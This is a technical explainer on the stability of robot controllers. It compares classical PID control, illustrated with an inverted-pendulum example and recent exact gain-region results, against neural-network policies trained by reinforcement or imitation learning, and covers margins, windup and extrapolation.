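# Stability and Brittleness of Learned Robot Controllers Compared with PID Control

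## Feedback loops, PID controllers and learned policies

A robot controller reads sensors and sends commands to motors, usually tens to thousands of times a second, to make the robot hold a posture, follow a path or stay on its feet. The most common kind in engineering is the PID controller, a formula with three adjustable numbers. Robot builders now also use neural networks trained in simulation. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) notes that reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, has become the leading method for legged robots. It has produced acrobatics that earlier controllers did not achieve. Such a network can outperform a PID controller in the conditions it was trained in and still fail because of an odd starting pose, a biased sensor or a short delay that the PID controller would tolerate.

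### The loop and the pendulum

Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Its state is the set of numbers that, together with future commands, determines how it will move. The setpoint is the desired value of a measured quantity, and the error is the setpoint minus the measurement. The plant and its controller form a closed loop, in which a command moves the plant, the movement changes the measurement, and the measurement changes the next command. Stability is therefore a property of the whole loop, so a controller that keeps one machine steady can make another unstable.

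A rod standing upright on a motorised pivot is about the simplest plant that falls over without control. It is also less of a toy than it looks, since most robot arms with several links move like a set of coupled pendulums, as Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, points out. Let x be the angle from vertical in radians, x′ the angular velocity and x″ the angular acceleration. For a mass m on a rod of length l, the lecture slides of *ECE171A*, a course on linear control, give ml²x″ = mgl sin x. Adding a motor torque, setting l to one metre and dividing by ml² leaves

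x″ = 9.81 sin x + u

where u is the motor torque divided by ml². The state is the pair (x, x′) and the setpoint is x = 0. With the motor off, the pendulum can rest in two positions, upright and hanging. The upright one is unstable, because any tilt produces an acceleration that increases the tilt.

### The PID law

PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, write the command as a weighted sum of the error e, its accumulated total and its rate of change:

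u(t) = kp e(t) + ki ∫ e(τ) dτ + kd de/dt

The integral runs from the start to the present moment, and the three weights kp, ki and kd are the gains.

In this report, the standard gains for the pendulum are kp = 20 and kd = 5. There is no integral term, so the controller is PD. Since the setpoint is zero, the command is u = −20x − 5x′. At a tilt of 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees) and no velocity, gravity accelerates the rod away from vertical at 0.98 rad/s² and the proportional term pushes back with 2, so the rod returns.

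If a small weight hangs on one side of the rod, it adds a constant push of 1. The PD loop still settles, but at a lean of 0.098 rad, because the proportional term produces a force only when there is an error. A higher kp reduces the lean without removing it, and in many plants it also makes the loop less stable. In an example from Åström and Murray, gains of 1, 2 and 5 leave errors of 50%, 33% and 17% of the commanded change. The oscillation increases with the gain, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable.

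The integral term removes the remaining error. If the loop settles with u and e both constant, the accumulated error must have stopped changing, so e must be zero. This holds for nonlinear plants too, but it assumes that the loop settles, which too large a ki can prevent.

The derivative term makes the controller respond to a forecast of the error. The proportional and derivative terms add up to kp(e + Td de/dt), where Td = kd/kp, and the expression in parentheses is a straight-line forecast of the error Td seconds ahead. For the standard gains, Td is a quarter of a second. If a pendulum is still tilted but already swinging back quickly, the controller pushes it less, or pushes it the other way, so it overshoots less.

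Computers run the law in steps. With a sampling period Δ, Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, give the usual version, with a running sum for the integral and a difference for the derivative:

I_t = I_(t−1) + Δ e_t

D_t = (e_t − e_(t−1)) / Δ

u_t = kp e_t + ki I_t + kd D_t

Dividing by a small Δ amplifies sensor errors. At a period of 5 milliseconds, an error of 0.001 rad in a single reading shifts D by 0.2 and the pendulum's command by 1, as much as gravity pulls at a tilt of 0.1 rad. Practical controllers therefore smooth the derivative. Even with smoothing and a limit on the output, Åström and Murray's program needs only four multiplications and four additions between reading the sensor and setting the motor.

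### Learned policies

A learned policy does the same job with a neural network. Its input, called the observation, is a list of the robot's measurements of itself and the commands it has been given. The walking policy in *FlowStride* (2026) receives 45 numbers per time step: the rotation rate of the pelvis, the direction of gravity, the commanded walking velocity, the positions and velocities of twelve leg joints, and the policy's own previous output. The network passes the observation through a few layers, each of which computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. The last layer produces the action, which is one number per joint.

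These networks are small by the standards of modern AI but enormous beside a PID controller, which has three gains. The basic walking network in *SHOES* (2026) has 47 inputs, hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and 12 outputs, or about 190,000 weights. An ordinary network used as a baseline in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (2026) has 100,127. Félix-Arredondo and colleagues show that a sampled PID controller is exactly a recurrent network with three trainable weights, so the two differ more in how freely they can respond than in kind. A PID controller's gains are the same at every tilt, so if the pendulum's proportional gain is 20 at 0.1 rad, it is also 20 at 1 rad. A network with a hundred thousand weights doesn't have to respond so uniformly.

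Reinforcement learning sets the weights by trial and error. The designer writes a reward, a score for each time step, and training looks for weights that maximise the expected total

J = E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

where r_t is the reward at step t, γ is a discount factor slightly below one, and E is the average over simulated episodes. In PPO, the most widely used algorithm for this in legged robots, the simulator first runs many copies of the robot, adding random variation to the network's actions. A second network predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The algorithm then changes the weights so that actions that did better than predicted become more likely, with a cap that discourages large changes in one round, and starts again.

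Training takes many trials. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes policies trained on 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 1.966 billion time steps, or about fifteen months of walking at 50 time steps a second. Designers usually vary the simulated robots' masses, friction and other properties at random (domain randomization) so that the policy does not depend on one exact machine.

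This search can have the same aim as classical design. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani, 2025) uses as its reward the negative of a standard control cost, a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. The classical method finds the best gains for that cost by solving one equation derived from a model of the plant. Reinforcement learning approximates a solution from samples, which provide information about the plant only in the regions they cover.

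Imitation learning uses no reward. Training adjusts the network until its output matches the recorded action of a capable controller or human operator for each recorded observation. The network in *Controlling the Humanoid Robot H1-2 With a Simulated Biologically Plausible Network* (2026) learned to walk this way from recordings of another policy, which had been trained with reinforcement learning. For the pendulum, one could record the PD controller and fit a network to the triples of x, x′ and u. If every recording stays within 0.3 rad of vertical, the data do not determine what the network will output at 1 rad.

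The two methods can also be combined. *Holosoma-Tracker* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for following about 850 hours of recorded motion.

### Which layer is learned

On many walking robots the network never commands a torque. It outputs a target angle for each joint, about 50 times a second, and a faster PD loop at the joint computes the torque:

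τ = kp (q* − q) − kd q′

Here q* is the target from the network and q is the measured joint angle. Cao and colleagues' policy sends 29 such targets at 50 Hz to PD loops on the motor drivers of a Unitree G1 robot. In *SHOES* the PD loop runs at 500 Hz, so it computes ten torques for every target.

This arrangement is old, but using a learned policy as the top layer is new. Åström and Murray describe advanced control systems as hierarchies in which high-level controllers send setpoints to PID controllers below. The policy's target, however, is often a position the joint isn't expected to reach. Cao and colleagues scale the network's output so that one unit corresponds to a quarter of the joint's maximum torque, which makes the target closer to a torque command with a spring and a damper attached.

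A learned policy can destabilize such a robot even when the PD loop works exactly as designed. Suppose a policy for the pendulum chooses a target angle r, which the standard PD loop tracks using u = 20(r − x) − 5x′. For small angles, sin x is close to x, so if the policy holds r at zero, the net restoring acceleration is 20x − 9.81x = 10.19x. If the policy instead moves the target in the direction of the tilt, r = cx, this adds an acceleration of 20cx away from upright, and the upright position becomes unstable once c exceeds about 0.51. Similarly, every knee and ankle on a humanoid can track its target closely while the whole robot topples.

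Robot controllers differ in which parts are learned and which are designed by hand. In *Dataset-Free Compliant Humanoid Loco-Manipulation with Dynamic Online Posture* (2026), the only learned component is a policy for the legs and waist, while a conventional geometric calculation moves the arms. By contrast, the robot maker Figure uses networks in both the slow and fast layers. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller of 10 million parameters that issues actuator commands at 1,000 Hz, tracks joint targets from a slower network above it, and replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written code. To judge a robot's stability, an engineer therefore needs to know which loop the network closes, not just that the robot uses one.

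### Stable, bounded, or good on average

A resting position is asymptotically stable if the closed loop stays near it and converges to it after starting nearby. Both conditions are necessary because a system can converge to a position without staying near it. Tedrake describes a controller that swings a pendulum up by adding energy. Nearly every motion eventually approaches the upright position, but a slight push there can send the rod all the way round before it comes back.

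The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the loop converges to its target. It can include every possible state. Zhao, Zhu and Guo (2026), in *Necessary and Sufficient Criteria for Global PID Regulation of Nonlinear Uncertain Systems*, call a PID controller globally regulating if the error and its rate of change go to zero from every initial state and for every constant setpoint. Motor limits can also make the region small. If the pendulum's motor is limited to u = 5, gravity exceeds the motor's torque at any tilt between 0.54 rad and π − 0.54 rad, so a rod released at rest just beyond 0.54 rad will fall under any controller.

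Bounded behaviour is a weaker property, which requires the state to stay within a stated set but not to converge. If the pendulum's kd is zero and the rod is released from rest at 0.1 rad, the quantity x′²/2 + 10x² + 9.81(cos x − 1), a kind of energy, stays constant. The rod then swings between 0.1 and −0.1 rad forever, with a period of about two seconds. With kd = 5, this energy decreases and the rod comes to rest. Lyapunov functions are used to turn this kind of observation into a proof. Boundedness is enough for some tasks, such as walking, where the robot should not converge to a standstill, but endless oscillation is a fault in a robot that is supposed to hold a cup still.

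Asymptotic stability covers every starting state in a region, whereas in an average, success from some states can offset failure from others. Suppose a pendulum policy earns one point for each step upright, in episodes of 1,000 steps. One policy falls immediately from one start in a thousand and otherwise scores full marks, for an average of 999. Another never falls but loses two points per episode to a penalty on motor effort, and averages 998. Training that maximises the average score favours the first policy. Figure's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a policy trained in simulation as "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Even this claim is too strong, because maximising an average does not guarantee that the policy will work on any particular simulated robot.

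In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested a walking policy for the four-legged robot ANYmal that had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held in difficult underground terrain. They trained a second network to choose small errors in the robot's estimate of its orientation, along with awkward commands and pushes, and found sequences that made the robot fall on flat ground. Because an adversary chose these sequences, they don't measure how often such a robot would fall in ordinary use. The falls show that a policy with an excellent record can have failures close to its normal operation that random variation in training did not expose.

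## What a PID loop guarantees, and when the guarantee fails

A proof can sometimes rule out hidden failures of this kind for a PID loop. The proof covers a class of plants, and the designer only needs to know that the real machine belongs to it. For many years the known conditions on the gains were stricter than necessary. In October 2026 Zhao and colleagues gave the exact condition for a broad class of plants with one moving coordinate.

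### The exact gain region

Each plant in the class obeys x″ = f(x, x′, u), where f is smooth. The designer need not know f, only three bounds on how steeply it changes. The acceleration may rise with position at a rate of at most L1 and with velocity at a rate of at most L2, and it must rise with the command at a rate of at least 1. *Necessary and Sufficient PID Gain Regions for Global Stabilization* (Xiang and Zhao, 2025) describes L1 as a bound on anti-stiffness and L2 as a bound on anti-damping. Gravity acting on an upright rod is anti-stiffness, since it pushes harder the further the rod leans. L1 and L2 don't limit how fast the acceleration can fall with position or velocity, so the plant may have springs and smooth friction of any strength. It may also carry a constant load of unknown size.

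A PID controller regulates every plant in this class, to every constant setpoint and from every starting state, if and only if

ki > 0, kp > L1 and (kp − L1)(kd − L2) > ki

The second inequality means that the proportional term is stronger than the anti-stiffness. The third limits the integral gain. The accumulated error lags behind the error, so in an oscillation the integral term pushes the plant in the direction it is already moving. At frequency ω, this is anti-damping of size ki/ω². At the edge of stability, ω² equals kp − L1, so the damping kd − L2 must exceed ki/(kp − L1), which is the third inequality rearranged.

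For the pendulum, the slope of 9.81 sin x is 9.81 cos x, which never exceeds 9.81, so L1 = 9.81. Velocity does not appear in the equation, but the theorem requires a positive L2, so we use a small value, 0.1. With kp = 20 and kd = 5, the product (kp − L1)(kd − L2) is 10.19 × 4.9, so any positive ki below about 49.9 is admissible. An integral term in this range removes the lean of 0.098 rad that the hanging weight caused, and the loop converges from every angle and speed. This includes starting with the rod hanging straight down, if the motor can deliver the initial command of about 63, more than six times the largest pull of gravity.

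Earlier conditions excluded many gains that work. The condition in *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of PID Control for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (Zhao and Guo, 2020) excludes kp = 20 and kd = 5 for every ki. The simplest way to satisfy it is to set kp and kd equal, at 20.8 + 2ki or more. A derivative gain four times the standard one would also amplify sensor noise four times as much. However, the condition covers plants with many coordinates and guarantees exponential convergence. Xiang and Zhao came closer to the exact answer. With the same bounds, their region for the pendulum includes ki values up to about 46.8.

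It may seem odd that three inequalities settle the matter for infinitely many nonlinear plants. One direction is easy. The linear plant x″ = L1x + L2x′ + u is itself in the class, so gains that fail on it fail on the class. Its error obeys

e‴ + (kd − L2)e″ + (kp − L1)e′ + ki e = 0

and the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard algebraic test of whether all solutions of such an equation die away, yields exactly the three inequalities.

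The other direction holds because this linear plant is the worst case in the class at every point. For any other plant in any state, small deviations obey an equation of the same form. If b is the rate at which the plant's acceleration rises with the command, the last coefficient is b·ki, and the other two are at least b(kd − L2) and b(kp − L1). The product of those two is at least b²(kd − L2)(kp − L1), which exceeds b·ki whenever the third inequality holds. A stronger motor or a stiffer spring therefore only makes the stability condition easier to meet.

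That still leaves a gap, because a system can be stable to small deviations at every point and yet fail to converge. This cannot happen in a two-dimensional system that has an equilibrium, but mathematicians have found three-dimensional systems where it does. The integral term raises the pendulum's state from two numbers to three. Zhao and colleagues closed the gap for this class by using the relations between the coefficients to construct a function of the state that decreases at a rate at least proportional to the square of the velocity, and that stays constant only when the plant is at rest at its setpoint.

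The theorem guarantees where the motion ends, but not how violent it is on the way. For a plant with a cubic spring, x″ = −x³ + u, doubling a large initial displacement roughly quadruples how fast the plant swings back, so the later motion can exceed any fixed multiple of the initial error. The theorem also assumes that the controller acts continuously and without delay. Every digital controller is sampled, but Zhao and colleagues leave sampled and delayed control as open questions.

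### Robot arms

Most robot arms fall outside this class. Coriolis and centrifugal forces grow with the square of the joint velocities, so no constant L2 bounds their slope, and the arm's inertia changes with its pose. PID has nevertheless long been the usual controller for industrial arms, and it was used on them for decades before theory covered that use.

In 1981 Takegaki and Arimoto proved that PD control globally stabilises an arm without friction or outside disturbances. The proportional term acts as a spring and the derivative term as a damper, so the arm loses energy until it stops. Gravity usually makes it stop in the wrong place, as the weight did with the pendulum. A designer can cancel the effect of gravity with an extra torque, but calculating that torque requires knowing the mass of whatever the arm is carrying.

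An integral term needs no such knowledge, but it can add energy to the arm, which makes stability much harder to prove. In *Stability and Robustness of Some Feedback Control Schemes for Robot Manipulators*, Miyazaki and Arimoto (1985) analysed a scheme with a separate PID loop on each joint. The early proofs were local, meaning they covered only starts close enough to the target. In *Stability of PID control for industrial robot arms*, Rocco (1996) still described the published results as "of dubious interpretation" and offered a new proof for rigid arms. In *Global Positioning of Robot Manipulators via PD Control*, Kelly (1998) noted that the textbook PID law lacked a global proof.

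Kelly obtained a global proof by slightly changing the law to integrate a saturated function of the error, such as tanh e, instead of the error itself. The integral then grows by at most one unit per second, however far the arm is from its target. For the pendulum, Kelly's conditions are kd > 1 and kp > 13.9 + ki, so the standard gains allow a ki of up to about 6.1. Loria, Lefeber and Nijmeijer (2000), in *Global asymptotic stability of robot manipulators with linear PID and PI2D control*, kept the linear law and obtained a global result by starting the integration only after a short transient.

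Other researchers kept the PID law unchanged and let the gains depend on the starting states. *On the PID tracking control of robot manipulators* (Cervantes and Alvarez-Ramirez, 2001) showed that for any given set of starting states, there are PID gains that bring the tracking error within any chosen tolerance. Control theorists call such a result semiglobal. A larger set of starting states may need different gains, so once the gains are fixed, the guarantee may cover only a limited region. Kikuuwe's *Alternative proofs of four stability properties of rigid-link manipulators* gives four inequalities under which semiglobal stability holds, along with a procedure for choosing the gains.

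Until September 2026, it was not known whether one fixed triple of gains could regulate an arm from every start. Zhao, Zhu and Guo (2026), in *On Global Regulatability of Robot Manipulators by Classical PID*, proved that suitable gains always exist for an arm with one joint, even if its inertia varies with the angle. Their sufficient condition, which allows for that variation, requires a kp above 49 on the pendulum, compared with 9.81 in the exact theorem. They also constructed, for every larger number of joints, an arm that no triple can regulate. Whatever the gains, there is a setpoint and a start from which that arm keeps moving forever or settles in the wrong place.

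This is a worst case and does not show that ordinary industrial arms behave this badly. It also assumes the same three gains at every joint. Kelly's version of the textbook law allows different gains at each joint, and the question is still open for that case.

### Gain and phase margins

A stability proof shows whether a loop is stable in the model, but not how far the real loop can depart from the model before it becomes unstable. Engineers usually express that with two numbers, the gain margin and the phase margin. The gain margin is the factor by which the strength of the loop can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate, expressed as an angle. Engineers compute it, as in Lessard's notes on *stability margins*, by finding the frequency at which a sine wave returns from one trip round the loop at its original size, then adding 180°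 to the phase at that frequency. If the phase margin is zero, the returning wave sustains itself and the loop oscillates. The textbook *Process Control* recommends a gain margin of at least 2.5 and a phase margin of at least 60°.

If the pendulum's motor has k times its assumed strength, small deviations obey x″ + 5k x′ + (20k − 9.81)x = 0, which is stable for every k above 0.49. The loop therefore stays stable however much stronger the motor is than assumed, but becomes unstable if the motor loses more than about half its assumed strength. Every unstable plant has such a lower limit, because a controller that is too weak cannot stabilize it. The phase margin is 48° at 4.5 rad/s, so the loop can tolerate about 0.19 seconds of extra delay before it becomes unstable.

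Admissible gains can still be bad ones because they can leave little phase margin. Adding an integral gain of ki = 10 lowers the margin to 43°, and ki = 40, still well inside the exact region, leaves only 11°. Cutting kd from 5 to 1 would lower the upper limit on ki from 49.9 to 9.2.

Zhao and Guo cite a finding that most PID loops in practice are poorly tuned. This is partly because of the best-known tuning rules, which Ziegler and Nichols published in the 1940s. In one version, the engineer raises the proportional gain until the loop oscillates, then computes all the gains from that value and the period of the oscillation. Åström and Murray find that the resulting loops lack robustness. They measure the smallest distance between the loop's frequency response and the critical point at which instability begins, which combines gain and phase. Control engineers also call this distance the disk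 margin, as in the University of Illinois' *Margins from Nyquist Plots*. For an atomic force microscope, the Ziegler–Nichols rule leaves a distance of 0.31, while a revised rule with gains about 60% lower leaves 0.61.

A more sophisticated design method does not necessarily do better. The classical optimal controller minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. If it measures the plant's whole state, the loop stays stable at any motor strength above half the assumed value and has a phase margin of at least 60°. When the sensors measure only part of the state, the usual remedy is to add a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the rest from a model and noisy measurements. The combination, known as LQG, is also optimal in that it minimises the average cost under the assumed noise. However, *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that it has no guaranteed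 stability margins.

Doyle's counterexample has two states, one motor and one sensor. With unit weights on errors and noise, the LQG loop becomes unstable if the motor is 5.6% stronger than the model assumes. No choice of those two weights raises this limit above 6.25%, and large weights shrink it towards zero. A PD controller with kd = 6 and an exact velocity measurement keeps the same plant stable at any motor strength above a third of the assumed value. LQG is as classical as PID, but its designers have to check the margins case by case, so classical design does not in itself guarantee robustness.

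Bode's integral also sets a limit on every linear controller (Stein, 2003). A controller that reduces the effect of disturbances at some frequencies must amplify it at others, and for an unstable plant the amplification outweighs the reduction. If the hardware responds accurately only up to a frequency Ω, the largest amplification is at least roughly exp(πp/Ω), where p is the rate at which the uncontrolled plant diverges. For the one-metre pendulum, p is 3.1 per second, so a person balancing it by hand, with a usable range of about 2 Hz, faces an amplification of at least 2.2. For a ten-centimetre rod the figure is about 12, which is why people can balance a broomstick but not a pencil. A smooth neural network behaves like a linear controller close to the setpoint, so training cannot remove the limit there.

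### Saturation and windup

The exact theorem requires the acceleration to keep rising with the command, but it stops rising when the motor reaches its limit. Stein therefore stresses that a real loop around an unstable plant is only locally stable. One example in his lecture is the JAS 39 Gripen, an unstable fighter aircraft whose prototype crashed on landing in February 1989.

With a torque limit of 5, no controller can bring the pendulum straight back to upright if it starts at rest more than 0.535 rad (about 30.6°) away. A controller could only let the pendulum fall and swing it up again. Even at 0.5 rad, full torque accelerates the pendulum back towards upright at only 0.3 rad/s², so a small push outwards is enough to make it fall.

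Velocity shrinks the recoverable region further. Under full opposing torque, x′²/2 + 9.81 cos x + 5x stays constant, so a rod passing through upright at more than about 1.6 rad/s will still be moving outwards when it reaches 30.6°, and will fall.

Saturation also causes integrator windup in controllers with an integral term. While the motor is at its limit, a larger command has no effect on the plant, but the integral term keeps accumulating error. When the error changes sign, the accumulated total is so large that the command stays at the limit for some time. In a simulation by Åström and Murray, a car with cruise control meets a hill so steep that the throttle saturates. The car regains its set speed after 25 seconds, but the throttle remains fully open, so the car overshoots and settles only at 40 seconds.

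An unstable plant may not recover from an overshoot, whereas a car just goes too fast for a while. Suppose the pendulum has an integral gain of 10 and the torque limit of 5, and someone holds the rod 0.1 rad off vertical for ten seconds. The integral term reaches −10, twice what the motor can deliver. When the rod is released, the motor drives it past upright at full torque. By the time the proportional and derivative terms have reversed the command, the rod is moving too fast for a torque of 5 to stop it. Without the integral term, the PD controller would return the rod to upright from the same tilt in about two seconds.

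Most industrial controllers need a remedy for windup. When the controller requests more than the motor can deliver, the most common remedy, back-calculation, subtracts the excess from the integral at an adjustable rate. In Åström and Murray's simulation, this eliminates the overshoot. Another method stops accumulating error while the motor is saturated. Caparroz, Soltesz and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Windup in PID Control*, find that engineers still choose the settings largely by rule of thumb. Windup persists if the integral resets too slowly, and performance can deteriorate badly if it resets too quickly. A method that works well for setpoint changes may also work poorly for disturbances. None of these methods expands the set of states from which the motor is strong enough to recover.

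### Coupled and underactuated plants

The exact gain region also applies to plants with several coordinates, each with its own motor, but only if the coupling between the coordinates is symmetric. Zhao and colleagues prove that without this symmetry, no fixed gains work for the whole class, even if every coordinate has its own kp, ki and kd.

Two coupled pendulums with the standard PD controllers illustrate the problem. A lean of x in the first pushes the second forwards with acceleration mx, and a lean of x in the second pushes the first backwards equally hard. Near upright, the pair becomes unstable once m exceeds kd√(kp − 9.81), or about 16. The coupling adds energy when the rods lean one after the other, and above this threshold the damping cannot remove it fast enough. Ordinary springs and gravity cannot produce this kind of coupling, because their forces derive from a potential energy.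 A designer who knows an upper bound on m can raise the gains enough to keep the pair stable. The proof rules out only a single choice of gains that works for every coupling strength.

Coupling through velocity can also cause instability. A gyroscopic force, such as that from a spinning wheel, acts at right angles to the motion and does no work, so the two PD loops stay stable however strong it is. Adding an integral term with a gain of 10 to each loop makes the pair unstable when the gyroscopic coupling exceeds about 5.8.

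All these results assume a motor for every coordinate, but an underactuated plant has fewer motors than coordinates. If the pendulum stands on a motorised cart with a free hinge, one motor has to control both the rod's angle and the cart's position. A PD loop that accelerates the cart by 20x + 5x′, where x is the rod's angle, balances the rod with the same small-angle behaviour as before. But if the rod starts from rest at 0.1 rad, the cart ends up rolling away at a steady 0.48 m/s, because the loop doesn't respond to the cart's position.

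Adding an integral term on the angle stops the cart only if the angle sensor is exact. If the sensor is off by 0.01 rad, the controller holds the rod at a slight lean and the cart keeps accelerating at about 0.1 m/s². A second loop on the cart's position can fix this, but the two loops share one motor, so the designer has to choose their gains together.

A legged robot has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Its motors turn the joints, but they can push the trunk as a whole only through the robot's contact with the ground. However well an engineer tunes the joints' PD loops, the layer above them has to balance the robot.

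## How a network's feedback gain changes across its inputs

On many legged robots, a learned policy balances the trunk, and its response to a tilt can vary a great deal from one state to another. A PID controller's gains are the same in every state, so its corrective push measured at one tilt predicts its push at any other, up to the motor's limits. The same measurement on a network may predict its push only at nearby tilts.

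The local gain is how much the output changes for a small change in the input at a given point. With several inputs and outputs, it is a matrix of slopes called the Jacobian. The standard PD controller has slopes of −20 for the angle and −5 for the angular velocity in every state.

### A patchwork of linear controllers

Many policies are built from ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive; otherwise it outputs zero. Any given observation therefore switches some units on and leaves the rest off. As long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network only multiplies by constants and adds, so a policy for the pendulum computes

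u = −p x − d x′ + b

where the numbers p, d and b belong to the pattern. Within one patch of the state space the network is a PD controller with an offset. In the next patch it is a different PD controller. The commands agree at the border, but the gains jump.

In gain scheduling, engineers also give a controller different gains for different operating conditions, such as an aircraft's speed, but they choose and test each set. Training adjusts all of a network's gains together, based only on their effect in the states the robot visited. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) show the effect of more data by fitting the curve x² with networks of twelve ReLU units. Going from 5 samples to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of bends in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly moved the bends to better places.

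Training changes a network's gains far more than it divides its patches into smaller ones, even in the states the robot uses most. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) studied policies of 32 to 192 units on four simulated walking and swimming robots. For each policy, they took the path the robot followed at the end of training and counted how many patch borders that path crossed as training progressed. On the simulated cheetah, the count grew by about 50%, so the path already crossed about two thirds as many borders in the untrained network as in the trained one.

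A pendulum policy's loop converges from every start if p is above 9.81 and d is above zero in every patch, though it may settle at a slight lean. Checking every patch would therefore be enough to prove convergence, if they could all be listed. But Cohan and colleagues cite a bound on the average number of patches that grows as the number of units raised to the number of inputs. For 64 units and two inputs, that is about 4,000. For a walking policy with 47 inputs, the list would be too long to check. Even a complete check would not prove convergence there, because the system has more than two state variables.

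### Beyond the training data

A ReLU network has finitely many patches, so the outermost ones extend to infinity and its output eventually follows a straight line in every direction. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training data. They proved it for very wide two-layer networks, and in experiments with other depths and widths, a straight line fitted the predictions outside the data almost perfectly (R² above 0.99).

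On the pendulum, the outcome then depends on the slope of the last patch. Suppose a policy matches the PD controller up to 0.3 rad, where the command for a rod at rest is −6. Beyond that angle, the policy's command could continue in three ways.

- If the slope stays at −20, the policy keeps working like the PD controller.
- If the slope becomes zero, the command stays at −6. Gravity exceeds it beyond 0.66 rad, and a rod released there falls.
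- If the slope becomes +10, the correction weakens as the tilt grows. The rod falls from any tilt beyond 0.46 rad, and beyond 0.9 rad the motor pushes it down.

All three policies behave identically in every test that stays within 0.3 rad. The data don't rule out the third policy, because the samples closest to the edge determine the last slope, and a few unrepresentative samples can change it.

A network of sigmoid or tanh units flattens out far from the data because each unit levels off at both ends. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, its output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the largest value in the data was 9. GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, are flat on only one side. A network of them usually contains units that rise in opposite directions, so its output keeps growing in both.

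When a controller's output levels off, it no longer responds to changes in tilt. The PD controller's output levels off once its motor saturates, which happens at 0.25 rad if the torque limit is 5, but the motor is then applying full torque in the right direction. A tanh network's output can level off at any value, including one well below the motor's limit. Clipping the output to the motor's range, as most training code does, only prevents the command from growing without limit.

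The outputs of networks with many inputs may level off instead of following straight lines. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often converge to a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing any input. Its evidence comes from image and text models, and Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference to bounded or normalised layers and to high-dimensional inputs. A walking policy with 45 inputs could extrapolate either way. The distinction matters little for balance, because neither a constant command nor a line with the wrong slope can hold up an unstable robot.

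Xu and colleagues also proved that a wide ReLU network recovers a linear law everywhere, however far from the data, if it has enough samples and they surround the origin in all directions. A PD controller is a linear law, so a network could in principle learn it completely from recordings near upright. But recordings of a good controller cover some directions very thinly. Suppose every recording starts with the rod at rest within 0.3 rad of upright. The rod then swings back, overshoots by about 2% and settles. It moves away from upright only during that overshoot, at less than 0.05 rad/s, whereas a shove makes it move away much faster. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, errors were much larger when the data left out some directions or held one input constant.

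### High gain and delay

Within the training data, the usual fault is too much gain. Suppose that near upright a policy has learned gains ten times the standard ones, so that kp = 200 and kd = 50. In a simulator without delay or noise, the small hanging weight that made the rod lean by 0.098 rad now makes it lean by only 0.005 rad, so a reward for staying upright will favour the higher gains.

A delay of T seconds turns the small-angle equation into

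x″(t) = 9.81 x(t) − kp x(t − T) − kd x′(t − T)

The frequency ω at which engineers read off the phase margin satisfies

√(kp² + kd²ω²) = ω² + 9.81

The phase margin is arctan(kd ω/kp), and dividing it by ω gives the longest tolerable delay, which is 188 milliseconds for the standard gains. With the tenfold gains, ω rises from 4.5 to 50 rad/s and the phase margin from 48° to 85°, but the tolerable delay falls by a factor of six, to about 30 milliseconds, because each degree of phase corresponds to a much shorter time at the higher frequency.

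Delays on a robot can easily add up to 30 milliseconds. A policy that runs 50 times a second holds each command for 20 milliseconds, which adds an average delay of 10 milliseconds to any lag in the sensors, the computer or the motor.

High gain also amplifies sensor noise. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) express the command's rate of change as the Jacobian times the sum of the velocities of the true state and the measurement error. The error term makes the motor respond to movement that did not happen. At a 5-millisecond sampling period, a reading error of 0.001 rad shifts the standard controller's command by 1. With ten times the gains, the same error shifts the command by about 10, which is twice the torque limit of 5.

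### Chattering and on-off commands

With that torque limit, the high-gain controller reaches full torque at a tilt of only 0.025 rad, so for most purposes it is a switch. Trained policies often end up close to one. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, using a deliberately trivial task with no noise or complicated motion, in which the best action equals the distance to the goal. The learned policy was still close to a step function, with one large action on each side of the goal, and its commands oscillated.

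In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) use optimal control theory to explain why the best command can lie at a motor's limit. In many plants, including the pendulum, acceleration is linear in the command u. The contribution of u to the total reward at any moment is then λu − c(u), where λ is the future value per unit of command and c(u) is the cost of the command. If commands have no cost, the best command is at one of the motor's two limits. If the cost is proportional to the size of u, zero can also be the best command. If the cost is u², the best command is u = λ/2, which varies smoothly with λ until it reaches a limit.

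Seyde and colleagues then restricted several standard learning algorithms to the two extreme commands for each motor. On most of the simulated benchmark tasks, the resulting policies did about as well as ordinary ones, which could choose any command. On several walking and manipulation tasks, the ordinary policies also mostly chose commands near the limits. On a cart-pole task with a cost on commands, the ordinary policy used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there.

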